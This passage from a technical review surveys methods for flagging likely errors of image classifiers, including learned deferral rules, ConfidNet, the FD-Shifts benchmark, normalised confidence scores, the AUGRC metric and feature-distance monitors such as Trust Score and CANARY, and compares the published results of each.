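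In the specialist test, the base model was a small network trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the second model was a larger network trained on every dog photograph but only a fraction of the others. When the larger network was trained on all the other photographs too, the learned rules did little or no better than confidence. As that fraction shrank to a few percent, they began to outperform confidence, especially when the system could defer only a small share of inputs. The probabilities were evidently enough to tell whether a photograph was likely to show a dog.

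In the label noise test, the training images of 10 or 25 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes had random labels, so neither model could learn those classes. The confidence threshold kept sending such images to the second model, which couldn't help. The learned rules left them with the first model and used the second on inputs where it could help. The same could happen with human review. If a scan is too poor for anyone to read, sending it to a radiologist takes time and doesn't improve the diagnosis, although a safety team might still want a person to see it and order a new one.

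The shift test used training data in which most CIFAR-100 classes had 50 images each and the others had 500, and a test set with equal numbers of every class. The larger model did better on the rare classes. Diff-01 learned to defer images from those classes to it, and its advantage over confidence-based deferral grew with the imbalance.

### When a learned rule falls back to confidence

In other conditions there is nothing to gain. If the second model's probabilities match the true ones exactly, predicting its confidence means estimating the true probability of the most likely class, which the base model was already trained to do. If the base model does this well, a small network that reads its output is unlikely to do better unless it has fresh data to learn from.

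If the second model's errors instead follow no pattern that the small network can detect, the best the network can do with MaxProb is predict the same average value for every input. Subtracting the base model's confidence from a constant ranks inputs by confidence alone, so MaxProb becomes a confidence threshold. RED also falls back on confidence when its correction goes to zero. Diff-01 has no such fallback. If it finds no pattern, its output is constant and cannot rank inputs, and it can match a confidence threshold only by relearning the value of confidence from its training labels.

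That may be why Diff-01 is fragile. In the dog test with 8% of the other photographs, where it is harder to predict which model will do better, Diff-01 overfitted its training data even though the network had only two hidden layers, of 64 and 16 units. In a theoretical bound from the same paper, part of the loss from using a learned rule instead of the best one shrinks with more labelled examples but is larger for more flexible networks. A very simple network reduces this part of the loss, but may be unable to represent the best rule.

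### What density-ratio losses change

Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, look for a more stable way to train such a rule. They start by asking on what data each model would look best. To find out, they give every labelled example a weight

w = exp(−loss / γ),

which is close to 1 where the model's loss is low and close to 0 where it is high. The temperature γ, a positive number, sets how sharply the weights fall. Each model thus gets its own reweighted version of the same dataset. If an input is much more common in the second model's version than in the base model's, it should go to the second model.

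A small network learns this comparison as a two-class problem. Every example enters training twice, once labelled "base model" with the weight w₁ and once labelled "second model" with the weight w₂. At the optimum, the network's output for input x is the base model's share of the average weights,

s(x) = w₁(x) / (w₁(x) + w₂(x)),

and the system defers when this share is low. A user can move the threshold to change the share of deferred inputs without retraining, but a new temperature requires a new network.

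With the zero-one loss (1 for an error, 0 for a correct prediction) and a temperature close to zero, each average weight is the model's accuracy on inputs like x. The rule then compares accuracies by their ratio, whereas the best rule uses their difference. Suppose the base model and the second model have accuracies of 0.9 and 1.0 on one input, and 0.1 and 0.2 on another. Deferring either input prevents 0.1 errors on average. The base model's shares of the combined weight are 0.47 and 0.33, so the new rule defers the harder input first. At a temperature of 0.5 the shares are 0.48 and 0.42, a smaller bias in the same direction.

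Soen and colleagues prove that, under the zero-one loss, the bias disappears if the two models have different temperatures matched to the cost of deferral. The guarantee holds for only one cost at a time. Their main experiments use equal temperatures, smoother losses and a freely varied threshold, so the exact guarantee does not apply and support for the method is mostly empirical.

The tests used CIFAR-100 and two sets of medical images, one of tissue samples and one of skin lesions, with the same three problems as in the cascade study: noisy labels, rare classes and a specialist as the second model. On clean data, where the confidence threshold is already a strong rule, all methods did about equally well. On clean CIFAR-100, deferring half of the images by confidence gave 70.2% accuracy, compared with 67.3% for deferring a random half.

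On the altered data, the density-ratio method was usually best or second best. Diff-01 beat it on CIFAR-100 with rare classes and on skin lesions with a specialist, but failed on tissue samples with a specialist. The confidence threshold did extremely badly on skin lesions with a specialist. The choice of loss also affected the results. One variant of the density-ratio method lost accuracy on the tissue samples too, and raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1 hurt in some settings. The method's advantage is therefore that it fails less often than its competitors.

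With the new loss, the small network still takes as input only quantities computed from the base model's class probabilities, so the deferral rule has no more information than in the earlier work. The two classifiers were trained on altered data, but the rule was trained on clean examples from the same source as the test data. Soen and colleagues warn that the rule could perform noticeably worse if the data in use differ from those examples.

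## ConfidNet and the FD-Shifts benchmark

ConfidNet is a monitor that accesses the base model's hidden layers and reuses what they have already computed from the input. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2020) describes it in full, extending a 2019 conference paper. ConfidNet estimates the *true-class probability*, the probability p_c that the base model gives to the correct class.

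### Why the true-class probability separates errors

For a correct prediction, the true-class probability is the confidence. For a wrong one, it is the probability of a class that lost, which can be far lower:

| Output (cat, dog, truck) | True class | Confidence | True-class probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.99, 0.01, 0) | Cat | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| (0.99, 0.01, 0) | Dog | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| (0.45, 0.35, 0.20) | Cat | 0.45 | 0.45 |
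| (0.45, 0.35, 0.20) | Dog | 0.45 | 0.35 |

For a classifier with K classes, the prediction must be correct if the true-class probability is above 1/2 and wrong if it is below 1/K. Between 1/K and 1/2, the prediction may be right or wrong. These two thresholds are equivalent to the bounds on the loss that Scholz and colleagues used, ln 2 and ln K.

Confident errors are the easiest to separate by true-class probability. With ten classes, an error with a confidence above 0.9 leaves less than 0.1 for the true class, which is below 1/K. When Corbière and colleagues plotted both quantities for a network trained on CIFAR-10, the confidences of right and wrong predictions overlapped considerably, but the true-class probabilities hardly overlapped.

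But computing the true-class probability requires the correct answer, so the clean separation does not show that a monitor could achieve it. A monitor has to estimate the probability from the input. Let π_k(x) be the actual probability that an input like x belongs to class k, and p_k(x) the probability that the base model reports. The estimate with the lowest expected squared error is

Σ_k π_k(x) p_k(x).

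If the base model's probabilities are exactly right, this estimate equals the sum of squares that DOCTOR uses, and an auxiliary network adds no information beyond the outputs. If the base model's confidence s is close to 1, the estimate is close to s(1 − e(x)), where e(x) is the probability of error. In the earlier example, the 200 inputs with a 20% probability of error would score about 0.79 and the other 7,800 about 0.985, although the base model's confidence is 0.99 for all of them. So an ideal ConfidNet would catch these errors, but only if the hidden features distinguish the inputs with the higher error rate from the rest.

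### How the auxiliary network learns

Training has two phases. In the first, the developers run the base model on labelled images and record its penultimate-layer activations and the probability it assigns to each image's true class. They then train a small network of several fully connected layers to predict that probability from the activations. The network outputs a number between 0 and 1, and its loss is the mean squared error. The base model's layers stay fixed.

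In the second phase, the developers copy the base model's feature layers and train the copy together with the small network at a reduced learning rate. The original base model still makes the predictions. Each image therefore passes through two sets of feature layers, which roughly doubles the computation per input.

The first phase requires access to hidden activations, and the second also requires the weights. By default, the labels come from the base model's own training images. A company that rents a classifier through an online interface has none of these, so ConfidNet suits an organisation that built the base model or received its weights and training data.

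Corbière and colleagues also tried training the network directly on right and wrong outcomes. With a standard two-class loss, its average precision for detecting errors was 48.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 49.9% when it was trained on the true-class probability. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the figures were 50.0% and 50.7%. They suggest that a graded target carries more information per image, which helps when errors are rare. Scholz and colleagues discarded this information in their 2022 monitor when they cut the loss at a threshold.

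### The original results

The table compares ConfidNet with plain confidence on five base models. Average precision is measured for finding errors, as in the RED tests. The last column comes from a separate experiment in which ConfidNet learned from a held-out tenth of the data instead of the base model's training images.

| Base model and data | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, ConfidNet | Precision, confidence | Precision, ConfidNet | Precision, ConfidNet on held-out data |
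|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 0.973 | 0.979 | 47.3% | 59.7% | 38.2% |
| Small image network, MNIST | 0.985 | 0.987 | 36.1% | 45.5% | 31.9% |
| Small image network, SVHN | 0.929 | 0.932 | 46.2% | 48.6% | 43.2% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.912 | 0.921 | 48.4% | 53.7% | 53.0% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 0.859 | 0.872 | 71.3% | 73.6% | 73.8% |

With its default training, ConfidNet beats plain confidence in every row. The gains in error AUROC are small, at most 0.013, but consistent over five runs. Trust Score does worse than plain confidence on both CIFAR datasets.

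When trained on held-out data, ConfidNet does worse than plain confidence on three of the five base models. Corbière and colleagues attribute this to the small number of errors in the held-out data. The MNIST networks are right more than 97% of the time, so a tenth of the training data contains fewer than about 180 errors. On CIFAR-100, the base model was right on 95.6% of its training images but only 66.0% of the held-out ones. That gives roughly 2,000 errors in the training set and 1,700 in the held-out set, and ConfidNet performed about equally well when trained on either. For an accurate base model, someone without the training data would have done better with plain confidence.

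The second phase of training was also more important than the paper suggests. On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet's average precision after the first phase was 71.30%, the same as the published figure for plain confidence, so the whole gain came from the second phase, which retrains a copy of the feature layers. But on MNIST, the first phase alone raised average precision from 36.1% to 44.5%. Reading the hidden activations of a fixed network may therefore be enough for an easy task but not for a harder one.

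The case for ConfidNet has other weaknesses. Corbière and colleagues did not tune the baseline's temperature because, they said, temperature scaling leaves the ranking unchanged. That is true with two classes but not with ten or a hundred. They also compared ConfidNet with *Monte Carlo dropout*, which runs the base model many times with random neurons switched off and averages the outputs. On CIFAR-100, Monte Carlo dropout did better, with an AURC of 0.101, compared with 0.108 for ConfidNet and 0.113 for plain confidence. In Qiu and Miikkulainen's later tests, ConfidNet ranked well behind plain confidence.

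ConfidNet's developers also used it to choose which predictions of a street-scene model to trust as training labels. The model had learned from labelled video game images and had to adapt to photographs of real streets. The developers warned that ConfidNet's estimates could suffer dramatically from this change, so they added a training objective that makes its outputs on the two kinds of image hard to tell apart. The adapted model's score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, rose from 47.6% to 49.0%. This approach requires images from the new setting, but not labels for them.

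### What FD-Shifts criticised

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) tested ConfidNet much more broadly in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. They presented their benchmark, FD-Shifts, at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2023. The benchmark grew out of three criticisms of how researchers had been evaluating confidence scores.

Researchers in several fields were working on the same problem with different metrics and rarely compared their methods. Some metrics also did not account for how a method changes the classifier. For example, if a training method causes a classifier to make extra mistakes that are easy to detect, its error AUROC goes up even though the system has become worse.

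Second, most tests covered very few causes of failure. Work on misclassification used test images from the same source as the training images, while work on outliers used images of new classes. Neither covered the many cases in between, where images of familiar classes look different from the training images, as with tissue images from another hospital's scanner.

The third criticism is that researchers usually present outlier detection as a way to prevent wrong predictions, but test how well a score identifies images from a different dataset, whether or not the classifier gets those images wrong. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* made a similar objection in the same year.

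Jaeger and colleagues therefore label every prediction as right or wrong and use AURC as the main metric, because it reflects both the classifier's accuracy and the quality of the ranking. They use six datasets: wildlife camera photographs (iWildCam), microscope images of tissue (CAMELYON), a regrouped version of ImageNet (BREEDS), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. Besides ordinary test images, the benchmark includes three kinds of distribution shift:

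- *Sub-class shift* keeps the classes but changes what their members look like. A classifier of apes and bears might meet a species of ape that was absent from its training data.
- *Corruption shift* adds one of 15 kinds of damage, such as blur or noise, at five levels of intensity.
- *New-class shift* adds images that belong to none of the classes. The ape and bear classifier might meet a meerkat, which is close to its task, or a house number, which is not.

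Every prediction on an image from a new class is wrong, so the right response is always to reject it. In tests with new classes, Jaeger and colleagues leave out the base model's errors on familiar images to keep the focus on the new ones.

### ConfidNet against the softmax baseline

Jaeger and colleagues' main finding was that no method they tested from the literature beat softmax confidence across a realistic range of failures. The methods included ConfidNet, two that learn a confidence score while training the classifier, and several outlier detectors. They tested ConfidNet only with convolutional networks. The table gives ConfidNet's AURC multiplied by 1,000, and lower is better.

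| Test images | Plain confidence | ConfidNet | Confidence averaged over dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 62.3 | 143 | 52.6 |
| iWildCam, sub-class shift | 69.5 | 144 | 65.9 |
| BREEDS | 8.19 | 8.30 | 7.79 |
| BREEDS, sub-class shift | 175 | 176 | 173 |
| CAMELYON | 10.1 | 5.04 | 6.93 |
| CAMELYON, sub-class shift | 143 | 132 | 151 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 72.7 | 67.0 |
| CIFAR-100, sub-class shift | 230 | 232 | 217 |
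| CIFAR-100, corruption | 289 | 290 | 269 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.62 | 5.32 | 5.23 |
| CIFAR-10, corruption | 93.0 | 88.8 | 81.4 |
| SVHN | 4.85 | 4.81 | 4.75 |

ConfidNet beats plain confidence in five of these twelve tests and loses in seven. Most of the differences are small, but ConfidNet more than doubles the AURC on iWildCam and halves it on the ordinary CAMELYON images. The CAMELYON results varied so much between runs that Jaeger and colleagues averaged ten runs. In the eleven tests with new classes, ConfidNet wins five, loses five and ties one.

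The table shows that ConfidNet sometimes helps, but a user could not have known in advance whether it would. Its loss on iWildCam is far larger in absolute terms than its gain on ordinary CAMELYON images, and plain confidence has no comparable drop.

Averaging over dropout beats ConfidNet in ten of the twelve tests, but we can learn little about monitors from this comparison. Jaeger and colleagues confirm that ConfidNet has a better error AUROC than dropout on the CIFAR datasets. Dropout has the better AURC because it improves the classifier's accuracy. Someone who has to keep a base model's predictions unchanged cannot use that improvement, so plain confidence is the right baseline for them.

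Even against that baseline, FD-Shifts did not reproduce the original result on CIFAR-100. Corbière and colleagues had found that ConfidNet had a lower AURC than plain confidence, but in FD-Shifts its AURC was slightly higher. The base model in FD-Shifts correctly classified 73.3% of the ordinary test images, so it was probably stronger than the original VGG16 and may have left ConfidNet less to correct.

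### Errors hidden by rounding

FD-Shifts did not report results for confident errors alone, but it did find a rounding problem that affects them. Computers usually store the softmax output in 32 bits, which rounds a probability extremely close to 1 to exactly 1. For a vision transformer, a more accurate kind of network, this happened on 82% of the CIFAR-10 test images. All of those predictions had the same confidence, so no threshold could separate them.

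When Jaeger and colleagues computed the softmax in 64 bits, rounding affected only about 2% of the images, and the error AUROC rose from 0.859 to 0.949. A gain of that size is possible only if at least about a fifth of the network's errors had a rounded confidence of exactly 1. The digits lost to rounding therefore helped distinguish some of the most confident errors from correct predictions. A developer with access to the logits can recover those digits by recomputing the softmax in 64 bits, but a customer who receives only rounded probabilities cannot. The customer might then credit a trained monitor with finding a difference that the base model had already computed.

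### The monitors that FD-Shifts left out

The benchmark's conclusion about learned monitors rests on fewer methods than its wording suggests. Of the three methods that learn a confidence score, two train it jointly with the classifier, which is impossible when the base model is fixed. The third, ConfidNet, normally learns from the base model's training images. The benchmark did not include Risk Advisor, RED or the loss-trained monitor of Scholz and colleagues. It therefore does not show how well a monitor would do after learning from a large held-out set of the base model's errors, or from a few labelled examples of the shifted data.

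AURC also averages over every level of coverage, so it does not show whether ConfidNet catches confident errors. Showing that would require a comparison restricted to predictions above a high confidence threshold, which was also missing from the evaluation of the 2022 monitor.

### Repairing the confidence score itself

FD-Shifts compared the other methods with the base model's unadjusted confidence, which for many classifiers is a weaker baseline than it needs to be. In *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, Cattelan and Silva (2023) examined 84 ImageNet classifiers in search of a better score that uses only the logits and can be tuned on a few held-out images.

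Their best method starts by subtracting the average logit μ from every logit. It then divides the largest result by a measure of the overall size of the vector:

score = (z_max − μ) / (Σ_j |z_j − μ|^p)^(1/p).

The power p is the only setting. A large p makes the denominator depend mostly on the largest logits and almost ignore the small ones. Here are two outputs from a classifier with five classes, with μ already subtracted and p = 4:

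| Logits | Confidence | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| (2, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5) | 0.753 | 0.996 |
| (4, 2.5, −2, −2, −2.5) | 0.813 | 0.914 |

In the upper row, one class leads and the other four split a quarter of the probability equally, which lowers the confidence. In the lower row, one other class has a substantial share of the probability. Plain confidence is greater for the lower row, but the normalised score is greater for the upper one.

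Like temperature scaling, this method needs only black-box access, because the logarithms of the reported probabilities can replace the logits. However, the interface must not round small probabilities to zero, because zero has no logarithm.

Cattelan and Silva measured success with a normalised AURC, which is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one. These are the results for the network with the worst confidence score and for an older network with a good one:

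| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| Confidence, temperature tuned for calibration | 0.351 | 0.185 |
| Confidence, temperature tuned for AURC | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Gap between the two largest logits | 0.194 | 0.205 |
| Normalised score, p tuned for AURC | 0.169 | 0.202 |

When EfficientNet's plain confidence was used, the error rate among accepted predictions never fell below 5%, however many predictions the system rejected. At low coverage, the error rate rose as the threshold became stricter, so the predictions that the network ranked highest contained a disproportionate number of errors. With the normalised score, the system could accept 55.3% of the images at an error rate of 2%. The normalised score moved errors down from the top of the ranking using only the network's outputs, without a second network.

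Most of the improvement came from tuning the temperature for rejection instead of calibration. Confidence with a temperature tuned for calibration was the best calibrated score in the study, but it improved ranking only slightly.

Of the 84 classifiers, 58 gained considerably from the method and 26 did not. For VGG16, nothing noticeably improved on plain confidence, and the normalised score made the ranking worse. Cattelan and Silva recommend checking the new score on held-out images and keeping plain confidence if it does not help. Fewer than 500 images were enough to tune p for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. This is much less data than training an error detector requires, because the held-out images do not have to represent every kind of mistake.

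The classifiers that gained most tended to be *under*confident. Cattelan and Silva suspect the cause is training methods that soften the labels, for example by labeling an image 90% dog and 10% everything else. A network trained this way learns to spread some probability over remote classes, and the amount it spreads blurs the ranking of its predictions. Networks with very high confidences usually ranked their predictions well already, so the repair is likely to help overconfident classifiers least.

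The gains largely persisted under distribution shift. The researchers tuned the scores on clean images and tested them on corrupted ones. At the second of five levels of corruption, a ResNet-50's accuracy was 58.9%, down from 80.8% on clean images. To restore 80.8% accuracy among accepted predictions, the system could accept 52.3% of the images with plain confidence, 55.9% with a tuned temperature and 58.6% with the normalised score.

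The ConfidNet and FD-Shifts experiments both used untuned confidence as the baseline. If the baseline had been tuned, ConfidNet's small improvements over it might have disappeared, and ConfidNet might have trailed by more where it already did worse.

### AUGRC and the weight of a confident error

The metric behind FD-Shifts has since changed as well. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue that AURC, the original metric, gives too much weight to errors near the top of the ranking. Three of them had worked on FD-Shifts and were criticising their own earlier recommendation.

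Selective risk divides accepted errors by accepted predictions, so at low coverage a single error has a huge effect on it. Traub and colleagues divide by all inputs instead, which gives the remaining error rate. Averaging that over all coverages gives the *AUGRC*, the area under the generalised risk–coverage curve. For 10,000 predictions, one error adds the following amounts to each metric, multiplied by 10,000:

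| Position of the error, from most to least trusted | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.79 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 5,000 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 9,000 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

An error at the very top of the ranking counts about fourteen times as much as one in the middle under AURC, but only twice as much under AUGRC. In FD-Shifts, the vision transformer had an AURC of 0.00095 on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. A single mislabelled test image could double that, because moving one error from the bottom of the ranking to the top would add about 0.00098.

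AUGRC is easy to compute from the base model's overall error rate ε and the error AUROC A:

AUGRC = ε [(1 − ε)(1 − A) + ε/2].

In the first section's example of 8,000 predictions, the monitor lowers AUGRC from 0.0050 to 0.0026. The formula also shows that, for a fixed base model, AUGRC ranks monitors in the same order as the error AUROC. AUGRC is more useful than the error AUROC for comparing systems whose classifiers differ in accuracy.

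Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets and found that the new metric substantially changed their ranking on five. The order of methods in FD-Shifts therefore depends partly on the use of AURC, and small differences in its results are unreliable. The choice of metric is less likely to explain a collapse as large as ConfidNet's on iWildCam.

AURC's emphasis on the most confident predictions is not obviously a flaw for someone worried about confident errors, since those errors pass a confidence threshold. Its drawback is that very few errors can decide the result.

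### Whether the verdict still holds

The conclusion of FD-Shifts still looks right in 2026 for a single score used without tuning. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) mixed ordinary test images with outliers and counted every accepted outlier as an error. On ImageNet with near outliers, which resemble the familiar classes, no other score they tested had a lower AURC than plain confidence. With far outliers, such as pictures of textures, only one did. On CIFAR-100, a few scores that combine confidence with a second signal beat plain confidence by about 2% with near outliers, and most scores beat it with far outliers.

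Li and colleagues propose using two scores instead of one, each with its own threshold. One score measures how familiar the input is, the other estimates how likely the prediction is to be correct, and the system accepts only inputs that pass both thresholds. They extend AURC to this setting by taking, at each coverage, the lowest selective risk that any pair of thresholds achieves. The table gives the results, multiplied by 1,000, with plain confidence as one score and the best available outlier score as the other.

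| Base model and data | Outliers | Confidence alone | Confidence and best second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Near | 202.4 | 196.5 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Far | 367.6 | 313.1 |
| DeiT-B, ImageNet | Near | 241.4 | 226.2 |
| DeiT-B, ImageNet | Far | 98.1 | 77.3 |
| DINOv3, ImageNet | Near | 168.3 | 146.4 |
| DINOv3, ImageNet | Far | 48.1 | 39.3 |

Li and colleagues describe the benefit of the second score as marginal for near outliers. The score lowers the result by 3% with ResNet-18, which fits that description, but by 13% with DINOv3, a much larger network. For far outliers, the reduction ranges from 15% to 21%. Many of the outlier scores require hidden features, but one needs only outputs. It compares the class probabilities with a typical output for each class. With DeiT-B, it achieved most of the gain (229.5 with near outliers and 83.4 with far ones).

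These figures are optimistic, because the metric uses thresholds tuned on the test data. Two scores can never do worse than one by this measure, since one threshold can be set so low that it rejects nothing. A user has to choose both thresholds in advance, without knowing what outliers will appear.

Li and colleagues ran one experiment under that condition. They chose thresholds on a mixture of CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 images, then tested on CIFAR-100 mixed with handwritten digits. They measured F1, which combines the share of accepted predictions that are correct with the share of familiar inputs that the system accepts and classifies correctly.

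| Thresholds chosen on | Confidence alone | Outlier score alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation data | 24.4% | 24.9% | 26.0% |
| Test data | 27.2% | 30.3% | 31.9% |

When the thresholds come from the validation data, using both scores is still the best option, but its lead over confidence alone shrinks from 4.7 percentage points to 1.6. Confidence alone with the best threshold for the test data would have done better than both scores with thresholds from the validation data. The best confidence threshold was 0.952 on the validation data and 0.766 on the test data, so a user who applied the validation threshold would have rejected far too many correct predictions.

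## Distances in feature space: CANARY and ShiftGuard

ConfidNet trains a network on the base model's hidden features. A monitor can also use those features without training a network, by measuring the distances between them. If the base model labels an image "cat" but the image's features are far from those of every known cat, the prediction is suspect even at a confidence of 0.99. This kind of monitor needs labelled examples for comparison, but few or none of them have to be examples the base model got wrong, which are scarce when the model is good.

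### Trust Score

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, proposed the best-known score of this kind. It starts from a set of labelled examples, such as the training data. Within each class, the method discards a fraction of the examples that are furthest from their tenth-nearest neighbour, since these may be outliers. It then compares a new input with the examples that remain:

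Trust Score = (distance to the nearest example of any other class) / (distance to the nearest example of the predicted class).

Suppose an image is at distance 4 from the nearest cat, 2 from the nearest dog and 9 from the nearest truck. If the base model predicts "cat", the score is 2/4 = 0.5. If it predicts "dog", the score is 4/2 = 2. A score below 1 means that the nearest example has a different label from the one the base model predicted. The formula ignores the base model's confidence, so a prediction made with 0.99 confidence can get a very low score. The distances can be measured between raw inputs, which requires only black-box access and labelled data, or between hidden-layer activations.

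Jiang and colleagues prove that, with enough data and well-behaved classes, a low score means the base model did not predict the most probable class, and a high score means it did. But the most probable class can still be wrong. In the first section's example, the predicted class is right 80% of the time even on the 200 riskiest inputs, so it is the most probable class, and the theorem rules out a very low score for those inputs. It also rules out a very low score for any prediction with an error probability below 50%, although Chow's rule may reject predictions with a much lower error probability.

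The proofs also show why the method needs many more examples when there are more features. It has to find where the examples of each class are dense, and the bound on its error in doing so shrinks no faster than n^(−1/(2D)) for n examples with D features. With only ten features, halving that bound takes 2^20, or about a million, times as many examples. If the data lie near a surface with fewer dimensions, the surface's dimension replaces D, so the method could still work on images whose features vary in only a few ways.

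On five small tabular datasets, Trust Score was better at finding errors than the classifiers' own confidence. On a small dataset of handwritten digits, its lead shrank as the network trained for longer and became more accurate. With pre-trained networks on larger image datasets, it offered little or no improvement, and Jiang and colleagues call the CIFAR-100 result "essentially a negative result". Switching to a different layer or compressing the features to 20 dimensions made little difference.

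### How CANARY works

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, argue that most feature distances fail because they repeat what the confidence already shows. Their monitor, CANARY, tries to measure only what the confidence leaves out, and then adjusts the confidence with it:

1. It takes the penultimate-layer features of training images that the base model classifies correctly and finds the directions in which they vary most, using principal component analysis. For a new image, it subtracts the average features and removes the 512 main directions. ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 768 features, has a residual of 256 dimensions left.
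2. It measures the distance from this residual to the 100th-nearest stored residual of the predicted class.
3. It converts the distance to a percentile s_r, the share of correctly classified validation images that have a greater distance. It also converts the confidence to a percentile s_m, the share of those images whose confidence is no higher. Low values are suspect in both cases.
4. It combines the two as S = w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r.

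Shin and Kim tune only one setting for each network, the weight w. They choose the value that gives the best error AUROC on ordinary validation images, and it ranges from 0.70 to 0.95 across their networks.

CANARY requires internal features, so black-box access is not enough. It also needs at least 100 correctly classified, labelled images per class so that each class has a 100th-nearest neighbour. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, that is at least 100,000 images. But CANARY has no network to train, and its extra computation takes about 50 microseconds per image.

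The weight limits how much CANARY can do about a confident error. Suppose a wrong prediction has a higher confidence than 60% of correct ones, but only 1% of correctly classified images are as far from their class. We can ask which confidence percentile would give the same score S to an image at the median distance:

| Weight on confidence | Original percentile | Equivalent percentile |
|---|---|---|
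| 0.95 | 60 | 49 |
| 0.80 | 60 | 23 |
| 0.70 | 60 | 11 |

The unusual features move the error far down the ranking at a weight of 0.70, but leave it near the middle at 0.95, the best weight for ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50. At 0.95, even if only one correct image in 40,000 had a larger distance, the error would move no further than the 36th percentile.

### Do distances repeat the confidence?

Confidence is a single number computed from hundreds of features. ViT-B/16 has 768, and at any given point in that feature space, there is only one direction in which a small change noticeably affects the confidence. Small changes in the 767 directions perpendicular to it leave the confidence approximately the same. Shin and Kim call this a blind spot, but every single-number score has one, including CANARY's. They acknowledge that the blind spot only shows where further information could be, not that any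 exists.

Some networks also lose information about the features in their final layer. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, so its final layer loses at least 1,048 dimensions, and two images with identical outputs can have very different features. The final layer of ViT-B/16 has more outputs than inputs, so it need not lose anything. A customer who receives its unrounded probabilities could in principle compute similar distances from their logarithms. ResNet-50 was one of the networks that gained least from CANARY, however, so the lost dimensions do not seem to matter much for finding errors.

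Experiments that vary the distance give better evidence for the argument. When Shin and Kim used the residual distance without the confidence, comparing an image with its predicted class instead of the whole training set raised the error AUROC by 5.6 percentage points. When they combined each distance with confidence, the advantage shrank to about 0.2 points. Their explanation is that a distance to the predicted class mostly measures how clearly the image belongs to that class, which the confidence already reflects. The remaining information is about whether the image is unusual for that class.

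This remainder is small on average, but it matters on difficult photographs. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural images that classifiers often get wrong, the distance to the predicted class improved on confidence for every network. The distance to the whole training set helped less, and for ViT-B/16 it made the ranking worse.

Removing the main directions seems to matter less than the argument implies. When Shin and Kim varied the number of removed directions from none to 90% of the total, the error AUROC of the combined score changed by at most 0.0021. For Swin-B, another transformer, it changed by less than 0.001 between removing none and removing 512, while CANARY's average gain over confidence on that network was 0.0079. An ordinary nearest-neighbour distance within the predicted class would therefore have produced most of the gain. Shin and Kim argue that the main directions add nothing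 once the score includes the confidence, so leaving them in does no harm. That may be right, but it would make the first step of the method unnecessary.

### Small gains in 385 tests

Shin and Kim's main test used five ImageNet networks, each on 77 sets of images, for a total of 385 comparisons. The sets covered 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity, plus ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions). The main metric was *excess AURC*, the AURC minus the AURC of a perfect ranking. CANARY matched or beat plain confidence in 382 comparisons by excess AURC and in 379 by error AUROC, where its largest loss was 0.0002.

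This is a good record, but 375 of the 385 comparisons involve artificial corruptions, and many of these apply the same corruption to the same photographs at different strengths. CANARY also gives confidence most of the weight, so it was unlikely to do much worse than confidence alone. The sizes of the gains, shown in the table in percentage points of error AUROC, are more informative than the number of wins. The last column is for ObjectNet, which was not part of the 385 comparisons. It is a set of photographs of everyday objects collected independently of ImageNet.

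| Base model | Weight on confidence | Average of 77 sets | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.80 | 0.45 | 1.35 | 1.46 | 0.77 |
| Swin-B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 1.13 | 1.91 | 1.46 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 1.56 | 2.80 | 1.74 |

CANARY's gains are larger on natural images than on corrupted ones, but they are too small to turn a poor ranking of errors into a good one. On ImageNet-A, ResNet-50's confidence had an error AUROC of 0.554, barely above chance, and CANARY raised it to 0.556. For EfficientNet-B4, CANARY raised the AUROC from 0.624 to 0.640.

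Other distances sometimes did better than CANARY. On ImageNet-R, a score called fDBD, which uses the distance to the base model's decision boundaries, beat CANARY on all five networks. For ViT-B/16, its AUROC was 0.856, compared with 0.829 for CANARY. But fDBD fell as much as 0.066 below plain confidence in other comparisons, and Trust Score fell as much as 0.133 below. CANARY's advantage is that it rarely makes the ranking worse, which is very important when a user cannot know what images the classifier will receive.

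A user can also predict fairly well whether CANARY is worth adding, because the gains were largest for the networks whose confidence ranked errors worst on ordinary validation images. To check that this was not just an effect of architecture, Shin and Kim compared two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in how their developers had fine-tuned them. The version with the better confidence ranking, at an AUROC of 0.878, gained 0.08 points on average. The other, at 0.865, gained 0.42 points on average and 1.04 on ObjectNet, where the better one gained almost nothing. This rules out architecture as the cause of that difference, but fine-tuning changes a network's features as well as its confidence, and the comparison covers only two versions.

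The pattern also suggests that tuning the baseline's temperature might achieve much of the same gain for a network like EfficientNet-B4. Cattelan and Silva found that tuning the temperature for rejection, which needs only outputs, greatly improves many networks with a poor confidence ranking. Shin and Kim compared CANARY with 19 other scores, including DOCTOR, but not with a tuned temperature.

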